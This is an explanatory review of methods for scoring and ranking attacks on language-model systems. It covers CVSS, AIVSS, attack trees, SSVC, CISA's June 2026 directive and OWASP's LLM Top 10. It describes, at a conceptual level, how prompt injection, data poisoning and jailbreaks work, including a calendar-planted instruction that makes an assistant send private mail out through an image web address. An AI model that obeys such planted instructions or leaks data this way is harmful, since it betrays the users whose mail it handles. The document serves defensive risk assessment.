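| Evasion | 5.40 | 6.60 | 6.70 | 6.90 |

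GPT-4o scored white-box jailbreaks as the most severe of the four attack classes and evasion as the least severe. Perplexity scored evasion as the most severe and white-box jailbreaks as the least, while Llama ranked prompt injection first. Kendall's W for the three models is 0.10, which indicates little agreement, so their combined ranking does not represent a consensus.

Two of the models put the same attack in different severity bands 55% of the time across these 32 attacks, compared with 59% for pairs of people in the experiment by Wunder and colleagues. The two sets of items are too different for a precise comparison, but the models were clearly not more consistent than human analysts. The models agreed more on model extraction, where all three gave identical impact answers for at least six of the eight attacks.

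In the last column, the combined score for evasion is higher than all three models' own scores because the study averaged their answers instead of their scores. For the fifth white-box jailbreak, the models' individual answers gave scores of 7.9, 7.4 and 7.5, but the combined answers gave 8.5. GPT-4o had chosen High for both Privileges Required and Confidentiality, while the other two had chosen None for both. Averaging turned both answers into Low, which no model had chosen.

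### The researchers' own checks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan caught some mistakes. For example, Llama first classified black-box jailbreaks as requiring user interaction because the attacker interacts with the model, but changed its answer when told that the metric concerns people other than the attacker.

Other corrections could have moved the models towards the researchers' own opinions. GPT-4o classified white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality. The researchers asked whether the attacks target integrity, given that they manipulate the model's internal calculations, and GPT-4o changed its answer. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical marks, the researchers asked for "distinct evaluations", and it changed three marks by one point each. The request produced those differences, which is a problem in a study of how much scores differ.

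The researchers also tested the method on nine CVEs that already had official ratings. The combined answers matched every CVSS metric for seven of the nine, but the models may have memorized those ratings, which had been public for years. The combined answers fully matched the SSVC ratings, which are much less widely published, for only one CVE. The researchers attribute some of the differences to attackers no longer using certain flaws as much. No outside expert checked the scores for the 56 attacks.

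Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. For five black-box jailbreaks, Llama gave the same eight answers that Microsoft gave for EchoLeak. Those answers produce a score of 9.3, but the appendix lists 8.2 for the jailbreaks. Correcting Llama's scores does not change its ranking of the four types.

### How good are newer models at CVSS?

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people who find security flaws. For each report, the finder and the software's vendor had agreed on all the CVSS answers. With the best prompts, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each put 49.6% of the reports in the right severity band. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.2%. A small model trained on similar reports got 56.3% right, but the researchers chose its training settings using the same 240 reports, so even that figure is probably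 optimistic.

The models mostly erred by rating reports too high. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Feng and colleagues suggest that a high score needs only one plausible route to serious damage, while a low score requires ruling out every route to worse damage, and reports seldom contain enough information for that. One report described a way to change an account's email address without a password. A more advanced model scored it 6.1 by assuming that the attacker could then take over the account, which was not claimed in the report. When the researchers rewrote the report to separate the finder's claims from the observed effect, the same model scored it 4.2.

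This tendency is another possible reason for the narrow range of scores in the 56-attack study, which also used GPT-4o. None of its combined scores was below 5.6 for DREAD or 5.3 for CVSS. If the raters tended to avoid low scores, even a good scale would have produced scores bunched near the top.

Feng and colleagues tested eight models, all but one from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) had several models score more than 31,000 recent CVEs in *From Description to Score*, and GPT-5 did best. Feng and colleagues report that it matched about 79% of the recorded answers. In the comparison of 40 flaws, GitHub and the NVD chose the same value 76.6% of the time, so GPT-5 agrees with official scores about as well as two official scorers agree with each other. Its total scores probably match less often, since one different answer is enough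 to change them.

Models can also give good answers and then miscalculate the score. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a model's score followed from its own answers for only 3.4% of CVEs. Giving the answers to an ordinary CVSS calculator easily fixes this.

Training on past records helps much more than improving the prompt. In the same study, the untrained model's written severity label was right for 20.8% of CVEs, and training raised accuracy to 69.6%. But a simple program that used only the words in each description reached 65.3%, so vocabulary alone predicts much of the official rating. *VLAI* (2025) describes a small trained model whose severity bands matched about 85% of the official ratings published later.

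These studies measure accuracy as agreement with official scores, including the mistaken ones. A model trained on NVD records should therefore reproduce the habits of the NVD's analysts, such as their preference for Scope Unchanged, whether or not the analysts are right.

These methods also suit ordinary software better than attacks on language models. For example, *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Lu and Gourley, 2026) predicts CVSS scores directly from flawed C and C++ code. A jailbreak usually has no faulty line of code to examine, and poisoned training data rarely has a CVE record for a model to learn from.

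### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP takes a different approach with AIVSS, which adds ten factors about the agent to the CVSS 4.0 score. Version 0.8, from March 2026, defines the full mark for each factor as follows:

| Factor | What earns the full mark |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases |
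| Language | Plans and uses tools on the basis of ordinary-language prompts |
| Context | Makes decisions from wide information about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Varies a lot in behaviour, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps memories between sessions |
| Identity | Can take on different roles or cross between customers' systems |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex arrangements with other agents |
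| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or generate and run code |

With B for the CVSS base score and F for the sum of the factors (each still 0, 0.5 or 1), the formula is

uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × t

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × m

The threat term t is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if there is a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation term m is 1 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, analysts use t = 0.97 and m = 1. OWASP justifies the high default for t by arguing that an exploit written in plain language takes almost no work to turn into a real attack.

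The uplift raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker injects instructions into a public-facing agent with internal tools for generating code, and the agent infects the company's systems. The CVSS base score is 9.4. The agent gets half marks for persistence and self-modification and full marks for everything else, so F = 9.

The first column below shows that example. The second changes only the Tools factor, which drops to 0. The third is a hypothetical agent that can only answer questions. With no tools, an injection can do little more than slant its answers, so suppose the CVSS base score is 5.3. This agent gets full marks for non-determinism and opacity, half marks for language, context and persistence, and 0 for the other factors.

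| Step | With tools | Tools factor at 0 | Answers questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score, B | 9.4 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Sum of factors, F | 9.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Gap, 10 − B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Uplift | 0.6 × 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.52 | 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.47 | 4.7 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 1.60 |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 9.9 (Critical) | 9.9 (Critical) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Version 0.5 formula | 8.9 (High) | 8.4 (High) | 4.3 (Medium) |

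Removing tool access from the agent factors alone does not change the rounded score. The third agent scores lower because its CVSS score is lower. The uplift narrows the gap between the first and third agents from 4.1 points under CVSS to 3.0 under AIVSS.

### What changed from version 0.5

Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors, as Aviv and colleagues did in their study of AI shopping agents. That formula could rate a serious flaw well below its CVSS score just because the agent was simple. In version 0.8, the factors can only raise the score, and the threat term affects only the amount they add instead of the whole score. A new mitigation term can still bring the result below the CVSS score.

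The change can move a flaw into a different severity band even if the flaw is the same. Aviv and colleagues scored a threat to a purchase at 7.2 (High). With the same CVSS and factor scores, it would score 9.4 (Critical) in version 0.8.

AIVSS scores bunch near the top of the scale. OWASP's first four examples have CVSS scores of 9.4, 8.7, 7.1 and 9.4, which AIVSS raises to 9.9, 9.7, 9.4 and 10.0. OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent, so all four tie. For an agent with F = 9 and the default terms, even a minor flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 gets an AIVSS score of 9.0, which is Critical. Mansour Bahar and Wazan criticised older systems for failing to distinguish attacks, and the new formula makes that problem worse for the most capable agents.

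The mitigation term has a much larger effect. The first example scores 9.9 with weak defences, 8.2 with partial ones and 6.6 with strong ones, so the answer to a single three-option question can move the score from Critical to Medium. OWASP describes the value of 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

### Are AI-specific factors worth having?

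The best argument for these factors is that the same flaw can do very different amounts of harm in different deployments. OWASP compares a database flaw in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. The factors can also help a team decide what to repair. If a flaw has a low CVSS score and a large uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrating on the flaw itself, a remedy the team would not infer from the CVSS score alone.

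Critics can reply that CVSS 4.0 already covers much of this, because it scores damage to other systems. OWASP tells analysts to score that damage by considering everything the agent can reach through its tools and connections, so the Tools and Multi-agent factors count much of the same reach again. The AIVSS formula also adds and multiplies ordinal labels, which was the objection Spring and his colleagues made to CVSS. OWASP accepts that AIVSS scores are ordinal and warns against averaging them, which rules out the easiest way of turning scores for individual flaws into a ranking of attack classes.

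The factors also give raters more to disagree about. A full AIVSS score requires 23 answers: eleven for the CVSS base score, ten for the factors, and one each for threat and mitigation. If two raters had an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each answer, they would agree on all 23 only 9% of the time.

Some factors are hard to apply even with the written criteria. In the code-generation example, OWASP gives the agent half a mark for self-modification because it doesn't write or run code that changes itself. But the criteria give a full mark to an agent that can "generate/execute code", and this agent has tools for doing so. A rater could reasonably choose either mark.

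The choice hardly matters here, because half a mark changes the score by only 0.03. It matters more for flaws with low CVSS scores. At B = 3, two raters who differ by half a mark on each of four factors produce scores about 1.4 points apart.

The eight-rater test by Aviv and colleagues used the older formula, so its results would not carry over directly to version 0.8. A new test would also need to measure more than agreement on severity bands. For an agent with F = 9, a two-point disagreement about the CVSS score shrinks to 0.25 points, so raters could easily agree that everything is Critical and look reliable, even though their scores would be little help in deciding what to fix first.

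AIVSS also adds little to a comparison of attack classes on a single agent. If the factors, threat and mitigation are the same for each attack, AIVSS ranks the attacks in the same order as CVSS. The order can change only if the analyst rates the factors differently for different attacks or compares attacks on different agents.

AIVSS still scores jailbreaks poorly. If a jailbreak produces weapon-making instructions but gets a CVSS score of 0, the AIVSS formula would give it 8.7 on the agent with code tools and 3.4 on the agent that only answers questions, even though the attacker gets the same instructions from both.

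## Attack trees and decision trees

CVSS and AIVSS score an attack as a single event, although most attacks require several steps to succeed in sequence. A hidden instruction in an email leaks data only if the assistant reads it, obeys it and has some way of sending data out. An attack tree sets out these steps and lets an analyst compare different routes to the same goal. SSVC uses a decision tree, in which an analyst answers questions about a flaw to decide what action to take.

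### How an attack tree works

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of the tree and the ways of reaching it underneath. In its main example, the goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or install it badly in the first place. These alternatives form an OR node, because any one of them is enough. An AND node joins steps that must all succeed. For instance, to overhear the combination, the attacker must listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud.

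The analyst gives a value to each step at the bottom of the tree and passes the values upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest option, and an AND node takes the sum of its steps. In one version of the safe example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. If the owner raises the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can threaten that person instead.

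Schneier also drew a tree for reading email encrypted with the program PGP. People worried about the length of PGP's encryption keys, but the tree showed much easier routes, such as recording what the victim types. The example is a good argument for attack trees even if nobody trusts their exact numbers.

*Foundations of Attack Trees*, by Sjouke Mauw and Martijn Oostdijk, later formalized the method. It traces the idea back to fault trees, which engineers use to find which combinations of failures can make a system fail.

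Schneier mentions probability as another possible value but gives no rule for combining probabilities. If the steps are independent, the usual rules are

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule assumes that the attacker tries every option. If the attacker can try only one, the OR node takes the highest probability instead.

### Two routes to a mail leak

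Suppose an attacker wants to leak a firm's email through its AI assistant, and an analyst compares prompt injection with data poisoning as ways to do it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Route | Steps that must all succeed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The assistant reads the hidden text (0.5), follows it (0.1) and can send data out (0.4) | 0.02 |
| Data poisoning | Hostile examples enter the training data (0.05), their effect survives training (0.5) and something triggers it (0.4) | 0.01 |

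Injection is twice as likely to succeed, so it ranks first. If the attacker tries both, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%.

If another analyst thinks the assistant will follow the hidden text only 4% of the time, injection falls to 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.008, and poisoning ranks first. The order changes when this probability drops below 0.05. Attack tests can supply some of these probabilities and experts can estimate others, but the difference between 0.1 and 0.04 is small for a behaviour that varies with the model, the wording and the defences.

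Errors also multiply along a route. If the estimate for each of the three injection steps could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the result could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.16. The same uncertainty puts poisoning between about 0.001 and 0.08. The two ranges overlap so much that the original order is unreliable.

The choice of steps affects the ranking as much as the numbers do. A colleague might object that a poisoned assistant also needs a way to send the mail out, which the tree lists only for injection. Adding that step with a probability of 0.4 lowers the estimate for poisoning from 0.01 to 0.004. Injection then ranks first again, even at its lower estimate of 0.008.

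### What multiplication assumes

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The 0.4 for sending data out must be the chance for assistants that have already followed the hidden text, and these may be less well defended than average.

Suppose the firm uses one of two assistants, and the analyst doesn't know which. The careless one follows hidden text with probability 0.18 and can send data out with probability 0.7. For the careful one, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.1. The averages are 0.1 and 0.4, as in the original tree. But injection succeeds with probability 0.063 against the careless assistant and 0.001 against the careful one. The average of these is 0.032, rather than 0.02.

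Dependence can also make a tree's estimate of the danger too high. The earlier figure of an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts holds only if the attempts are independent. If the 0.4 is the chance that a fixed setting lets the assistant send data out, sending more emails cannot change that setting, and the chance of a leak stays below 40%.

The way an analyst draws the tree can change the calculated probability. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile message with probability 0.5, and the attacker then has two independent ways to get data out, each of which succeeds with probability 0.4. A tree with one reading step followed by an OR node gives 0.5 × (1 − 0.6²) = 0.32. A tree with two complete routes, each beginning with its own reading step, gives 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because it treats the single reading as two independent events. The cost of the cheapest route does not have this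 problem, because adding the shared step's cost before or after choosing the cheaper option gives the same total.

A Bayesian network can represent these connections. It is a diagram of events in which each event has a separate probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it depends on. The analyst must therefore supply more numbers. For example, a step that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs eight probabilities instead of one.

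### One tree, one goal

An attack tree ranks routes to a single goal, so it cannot rank attack classes in general. A jailbreak that produces weapon-making instructions does not belong in the mail tree, because it leaks no mail, but it might be the main route in a tree whose goal is obtaining those instructions. Schneier recommends a separate tree for each goal and warns that the values depend on the attacker. A criminal gang may accept costs and legal risks that would deter a bored student.

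*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* builds three attack trees for a medical assistant, one each for interfering with treatment, leaking patient records and blocking access to the system. Membership inference appears only in the tree about leaks, while prompt injection appears in more than one. Ranking the attack classes overall would therefore require judging how much worse one goal is than another.

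The scoring in these trees hardly distinguishes the goals by impact. Each goal gets a High rating for one kind of impact and None for the other two, and CVSS gives all three kinds the same weight. Dangerous medical advice, a leak of records and an outage therefore all get an impact sub-score of 3.6, and only the ease of the attack can separate their overall scores.

The researchers measure ease with the exploitability part of CVSS 3.1 instead of probabilities. An OR node takes the score of its easiest option and an AND node takes the score of its hardest step, so a route with three hard steps scores the same as a route with one. In the treatment tree, direct and indirect injection both get 3.89, the highest value the formula allows when Scope is Unchanged, so the tree gives no way to tell which is worse.

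Another rule makes the result depend on how thorough the analyst is. The researchers list five ways for an attacker to gain control of what reaches the model, such as hijacking a user's computer or intercepting web traffic. The injection that follows is rated Low in attack complexity if most of these are Low, and High if most are High or there is a tie. Four of the five are Low, and the path scores 7.5 (High severity). If a more thorough analyst added three ways with High complexity, the count would be tied at four each, exploitability would fall to 2.22 and the path would score 5.9 (Medium severity). More options can't make an attack harder, so this drop comes entirely from the scoring rule.

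The trees are more convincing as a guide to defences. The researchers found that many attacks pass through the same few points in the system, where one control can block several of them. A team can find those points without knowing exactly how the attacks rank.

### Would two analysts draw the same tree?

Two analysts will get identical results from the formulas only if they list the same steps, connect them the same way and assign the same values. Schneier expects the first analyst to miss something. He advises passing the tree to someone else to add more attacks, and repeating this over several months if necessary. This should make a tree more complete, but two teams following this advice could still end up with different trees.

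In an experiment, Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen asked 57 master's students to apply STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist of six kinds of threat, such as impersonating a user, tampering with data and blocking a service. The students overlooked many threats. This result concerns how complete an analysis is, which limits how much two analysts can agree but doesn't determine it. Two analysts who each find half of a system's threats might find the same half, but if their findings are independent, they will share only a third of the threats that either of them finds.

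Analysts can disagree even earlier, about what counts as success. Mantel and Probst (2019) argue that several sensible definitions of a successful attack can fit the same goal. In the mail example, one analyst might count a single leaked message, while another counts only a leak of the whole mailbox. The probability of sending data out could then differ greatly between their trees, although both wrote "leak the firm's mail" at the top.

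The medical trees begin with one research team's catalogue of threats, so they show what a careful team can produce but not whether another team would produce the same thing. Testing that would mean giving several teams the same assistant to analyse, then comparing their lists of threats, their tree structures and the route each team ranks first. A kappa calculated on a list of threats prepared in advance would not measure whether teams think of the same threats, which is the hardest part.

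### SSVC ranks by action

In SSVC, the answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to one of four standard outcomes: Defer, Scheduled (fix it during normal maintenance), Out-of-cycle (fix it sooner than usual) and Immediate. In CISA's own guide to SSVC (2022), the outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

Suppliers, which write software fixes, and deployers, which install them, use different trees. They can reach different outcomes for the same flaw because they face different decisions. Spring and colleagues presented the original trees in 2019 as a hypothesis for others to test.

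SSVC outcomes can differ sharply from CVSS scores. *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, by CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre behind SSVC, compares the two systems on nine flaws. One flaw that let logged-in users take over a company's financial database had a CVSS score of 8.8, but its SSVC outcome was Scheduled for both suppliers and deployers. Another that let an attacker make an insulin pump deliver a dose had a CVSS score of only 5.3, but its outcome was the more urgent Out-of-cycle for both groups. Unlike a CVSS base score, SSVC takes harm to people into account.

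### What the SSVC pilot found

CERT/CC used the same nine flaws to test whether analysts agree. Six analysts assessed each flaw as a supplier and as a deployer, using identical information sheets. They worked alone, then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers. CERT/CC calculated agreement only after this meeting, so the figures may include changed answers.

The table gives Fleiss' kappa for each question and for the final outcomes. The last column gives the largest difference between any two analysts on a single flaw, out of the largest possible difference.

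| Question or outcome | What the analyst decides | Options | Fleiss' kappa | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers use the flaw, or a working example exists | 3 | 0.807 | 1 of 2 steps |
| Technical impact | Whether the attacker gains partial or total control | 2 | 0.679 | 1 of 1 |
| Exposure | How easily attackers can reach the system | 3 | 0.480 | 1 of 2 |
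| Portfolio value | How important the component is to its supplier | 2 | 0.257 | 1 of 1 |
| Mission impact | How badly the organisation's essential work suffers | 5 | 0.146 | 2 of 4 |
| Safety impact | How badly people suffer | 5 | 0.122 | 2 of 4 |
| Supplier's outcome | Which action to take | 4 | 0.226 | 1 of 3 |
| Deployer's outcome | Which action to take | 4 | 0.295 | 2 of 3 |

The analysts agreed well about whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and poorly about how much harm it would do. Kappa is hard to compare between questions with different numbers of options, but the pattern also appears between technical impact and portfolio value, which have two options each and kappas of 0.679 and 0.257.

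Agreement on the action was low, although the disagreements were often small. No two analysts differed by more than one step on a supplier's action. Fleiss' kappa ignores order, so it counts a disagreement between neighbouring actions as heavily as one between Defer and Immediate.

These figures could overstate or understate agreement among SSVC analysts in general. Five of the six participants had written SSVC, and their shared understanding probably raised agreement. The only outsider exposed two places where the authors had relied on assumptions missing from the text. But the definitions were still drafts, which may have lowered agreement. CERT/CC then made about ten changes, including replacing portfolio value with a question about how useful the flaw is to an attacker. It did not repeat the experiment with the new wording, so the published kappas apply to the draft definitions.

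The information sheets removed another source of disagreement. In informal trials, CERT/CC found that people who reached different results had often understood the situation differently, because they had looked up different facts or had different experience. The pilot therefore tested only whether people interpret the same facts the same way, although analysts at work also have to find the facts.

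SSVC also has weights, as CVSS does, but they are implicit in the tree. After the pilot, CERT/CC decided that low exposure should reduce a flaw's priority more than before, and changed the tree to match. The same answers could then lead to a less urgent action.

### The US directive of June 2026

A version of this approach is now compulsory for US civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, sets repair deadlines according to four questions:

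- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

Press and industry accounts describe this as a move away from CVSS. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, contrasts the new approach with CVSS scores, and the software company Automox reports that CVSS is no longer a required input. This is true of the older of the two directives CISA replaced, which used CVSS to decide which flaws on internet-facing systems were urgent. But the other, from 2021, already based deadlines on whether a flaw was in the KEV catalogue.

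In its announcement, CISA (2026) mentions neither CVSS nor SSVC. The link to SSVC is still clear from the questions, and Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the directive as "informed by" SSVC. Tenable, a security company, also summarises the deadlines for the 16 possible sets of answers:

| Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | In the KEV catalogue, with total control |
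| 3 days | Some other dangerous combinations, such as an exposed system and an automatable flaw that gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other KEV flaws and several high-risk combinations outside the catalogue |
| 60 days | Lower-risk combinations, such as an automatable flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

Agencies must start meeting these deadlines on 7 December 2026. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that CISA tried the scheme on the flaws at one large agency and found that 1% fell into the three-day category, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The figures come from a blog post by two CISA officials, including Jonathan Spring, the lead author of SSVC. The scheme spread these flaws across its categories much better than SSVC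 spread the 56 attacks on language models, 47 of which fell into the most urgent category, but the figures do not show whether the 1% were the right flaws to fix first.

### Who answers the questions

The directive should produce more agreement than the pilot did, partly because its questions are easier. Verma and Hindman point out in *SSVC just got teeth. Half the decision was never in the CVE* (2026) that CISA left its SSVC questions about an organisation's mission and the public's well-being out of the directive. The two closest questions in the pilot, on mission and safety, had the lowest kappas. CISA kept technical impact and reduced exploitation to whether a flaw is in the KEV catalogue, which anyone can look up.

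CISA also publishes its own answers to every question except exposure. Agencies that copy them will agree only because they share a source, and they will all repeat any mistake CISA makes. CISA describes this service as covering every CVE. Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, puts the coverage at only 45.8%, though he works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing answers. Agencies have to make their own judgments about automation and control for the remaining flaws. The law firm Wiley Rein warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that the information they need may be incomplete or hard to check.

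A default answer can fill some of these gaps. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. This should make providers more consistent, much as the NVD's practice of choosing Scope Unchanged does for its analysts. It also means a provider and an agency could both follow their instructions and still give different answers for the same flaw.

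### The mail leak again

The two analysts who scored the mail leak 6.5 and 8.6 on CVSS could also disagree about its deadline. Suppose the flaw has a CVE number but is not in the KEV catalogue, and CISA has published no answers for it.

| Question | One analyst | The other analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly exposed? | Yes, because anyone can email the assistant | No, because outsiders cannot connect to the machine it runs on |
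| In the KEV catalogue? | No | No |
| Automatable? | Yes, because a program can send the emails | No, because the owner must ask for a summary |
| Control | Total, because the attacker directs the assistant | Partial, because the attacker can only read mail |
| Deadline | 3 days | Next major upgrade |

The decision tree replaces a score with an action, but analysts still disagree about the questions behind Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. That disagreement now affects how they answer the tree's questions, and different answers may lead to actions months apart.

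If CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, the deadlines become 3 days and 14 days, so good evidence of exploitation removes most of the gap. This helps less with prompt injection than with ordinary software, because prompt injection attacks are harder to detect.

Supporters of SSVC can fairly reply that a disagreement about one named question is easier to resolve than one about a number. A firm could decide once that an assistant counts as exposed if it reads outside mail, and all its analysts could apply that rule. A disagreement in SSVC also has no effect when both answers lead to the same action, whereas in CVSS it might change the score and reorder the list.

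But leaving out an important factor can make a tree more reliable. Suppose a federal hospital uses the insulin pumps from the pilot. The flaw gives partial control, and the attacker needs to be near the pump rather than on the internet. If the flaw is not in the KEV catalogue and an attacker cannot automate it, the directive lets the hospital wait until the next major upgrade to fix it. The pilot's analysts rated the flaw Out-of-cycle because they considered the danger to patients. They agreed poorly about safety in general, but that is a reason to define safety better, not to ignore it when deciding what to fix first.

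The directive also judges each flaw separately, but attackers can combine them. Verma and Hindman, whose company sells a competing ranking, argue that a flaw in an exposed IBM web server and another in Windows would each get a relaxed deadline, though together they could let an attacker take over a whole network. According to Tenable, the web server flaw would have a three-day deadline if it were automatable and gave total control, so the example holds only if the flaw doesn't meet both conditions.

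Rating flaws one at a time can miss attacks that combine them, including attacks on AI assistants. For example, one flaw might let outsiders add text to a shared calendar, and another might let an assistant load images from any website. Each looks minor alone, but together they could let an attacker plant an instruction in the calendar that makes the assistant send out private mail in the web address of an image. An attack tree would show the two flaws under one AND node, while applying a decision tree to each flaw separately could lead a team to postpone both repairs.

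## Ranked lists, surveys and structured expert judgment

Attack trees and SSVC take work to apply, and many teams start from a published list instead. The most widely used is OWASP's Top 10 for Large Language Model (LLM) Applications. OWASP (2026) reports that the 2026 edition passed 10,000 downloads within 48 hours. The list is based mainly on practitioners' votes, so its quality depends on their judgment and the method used to combine the votes.

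### Three editions of OWASP's list

The first edition dates from 2023. OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition in November 2024, and the third edition followed in August 2026. In the table, the 2023 ranks come from Astra's *OWASP Large Language Model (LLM) Top 10* and the later ranks from Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Entry, with earlier names | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
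| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning (training data poisoning) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
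| Improper output handling (insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. Improper output handling means passing a model's output to other software without checking it. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the numerical index that a system uses to find relevant documents.

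Prompt injection has ranked first in every edition of the OWASP list, while poisoning has fallen from third to fifth even though its entry has broadened. In the first edition, OWASP (2023) defined poisoning as tampering with training data. The entry now also covers tampering with models, and Invicti reports that the latest version adds attacks on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The prompt injection entry has also broadened to include hostile text that stays in an agent's memory. An analyst who counts corrupted stored knowledge as poisoning would therefore find some poisoning under prompt injection.

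Model extraction is harder to track because model theft, which ranked tenth in 2023, later lost its own entry. Infosecurity Magazine lists model cloning as one result of unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth in 2026. But that entry also covers outages and runaway bills, and OWASP attributes its rise to the resources and costs needed to tackle the problem, so the rise is not evidence that practitioners worry more about extraction. Jailbreaks have never had their own entry.

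Many of the entries are not attack classes. Disclosure is a consequence, excessive agency is a design fault, and misinformation needs no attacker. The entries also overlap, and one attack can fit those ranked first, second, third and tenth. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant send out private mail in the web address of an image, the incident is an injection and a disclosure. It also involves excessive agency, if the assistant had access it didn't need, and improper output handling, because a program loaded the image without checking the address.

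### How OWASP reached each order

More than 125 active contributors to the 2023 edition wrote up 43 candidate threats and cut them to ten over several rounds of voting. For the second edition, the project also used a survey and interviews. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said data privacy was the top concern among the people the project heard from, according to an article on malware.news. Sensitive information disclosure rose from sixth to second in the second edition.

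The 2026 edition was the first to use incident data. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Automatic classifiers found that 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders favored the vote because they saw the list as a consensus product and thought one noisy year of data should not override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. OWASP's older list for web applications relies much more on data. Its 2021 edition took eight of its ten categories from test results and two from a survey.

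The 2026 practitioner vote differed most from the incident data on injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten if the ranking had used incident data alone. They ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident data.

The weights do not fully explain how injection stayed first. Invicti describes disclosure, in second place, as the one entry on which vote and data fully agreed. If OWASP had averaged ranks, an injection entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would have scored

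0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Disclosure, second in both, would have scored 2.0 and taken first place. Injection could stay ahead if the project averaged scores instead of ranks. With V for an entry's vote score and D for its incident score, both from 0 to 1, injection beats disclosure when

V(injection) − V(disclosure) > (D(disclosure) − D(injection)) / 3

If disclosure had an incident score of 0.9 and injection had 0, injection would need a lead of more than 0.3 in the vote to rank higher. That is possible for such a well-known attack, but a reader who sees only the final ranks cannot tell how large the lead was.

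It is also unclear what the combined number measures. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incidents reflect what has caused harm. The average of the two measures neither severity nor risk.

### Does a low incident count mean a low risk?

OWASP attributes injection's low count to a "defense effect". Security teams spend heavily on defending against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", and the count understates the risk injection would pose without that spending.

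This explanation is plausible, but it could justify ranking injection first whatever the data showed, because a high count would be taken as evidence of damage and a low one as evidence that defences are working. Companies also spend heavily on preventing data leaks, yet disclosure ranked high in the incident record. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which suggests that any success in defending against injection comes from controls around the model.

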